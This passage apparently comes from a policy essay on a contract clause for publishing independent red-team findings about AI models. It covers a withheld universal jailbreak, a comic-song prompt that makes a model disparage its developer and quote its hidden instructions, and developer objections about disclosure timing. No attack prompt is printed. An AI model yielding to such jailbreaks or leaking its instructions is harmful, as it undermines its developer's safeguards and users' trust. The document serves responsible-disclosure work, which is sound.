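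The second tester finds that the same model, when asked for a comic song about its maker, calls the company greedy and recommends a rival's product in 70 of 100 tries. This is silly and endangers nobody, but the developer's communications team is horrified and asks the tester to drop the report.

It has no ground for this under point 2. The team does notice that one song quotes a line from the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and calls the line a trade secret. The claim is doubtful, but the line adds nothing to the finding, so the tester removes it. The team also shows that 20 of the attempts used an older version of the model, so the tester separates the two sets of results. The report appears on 21 June, with the songs and the prompt.

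| | Universal jailbreak | Comic song |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Withheld | Published |
| Model's answers | Withheld | Published, except one line |
| Success rate | Published after a fix or the delay | Published on 21 June |
| Name of the model | Published with the success rate | Published on 21 June |
| Latest date for the conclusions | 30 August | 21 June |

Under OpenAI's 2025 publication excerpt, both testers would have needed written approval.

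Real cases will often be harder to classify. The trick behind the comic song might also work on biology questions, and then an otherwise harmless report would contain a dangerous prompt. The developer could raise this under ground (a) and ask the tester to try the prompt on a few forbidden questions. If it works, the tester should treat it like the first prompt; otherwise, the developer has no safety reason to withhold it.

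### What a developer could still object to

The strongest objection is that the clause would let a tester reveal that a secret model exists, and rivals might learn something about how the model behaves from the published success rates. An extra sentence could require the tester to call it "an unreleased model" until the developer announces it or a year has passed since the test, whichever comes first. The university laboratory whose jailbreak worked on 42 of 60 requests could then publish that figure even if the developer never released the snapshot. A developer with few models in development might still object that readers could guess which one was tested.

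Some conclusions are commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of research speed to avoid helping other developers accelerate, but a tester's headline estimate alone could help them do so. The clause suits attack results better, because knowing that a rival's filter failed on 46 questions doesn't help a company build a stronger model. A contract covering both kinds of work would need separate rules for findings about capabilities.

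A developer could also object that 90 days is too short for a flaw that needs retraining or has no lasting fix. Publishing the conclusion would then point attackers to a model that is still vulnerable, and some of the harm would fall on customers. A longer limit for flaws that need retraining would be a reasonable compromise if the arbiter had to approve it.

Testers make mistakes, and a confident but wrong report can damage a company before its reply gets any attention. The clause doesn't let the developer block a conclusion it considers false. The developer can protect itself by choosing competent testers, sending corrections during the 20 days and publishing its own evidence afterwards. That may not be enough for a company that has just seen a flawed test reported as a disaster.

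Finally, developers can decline to sign. The clause applies only to companies that invite testers in, and those may already be the more careful ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise argues that if only some companies take part in audits, the responsible ones bear the burden while the weakest remain unexamined. A developer that accepted the clause would have its failures published, while a rival that allowed no outside testing could advertise a clean record.
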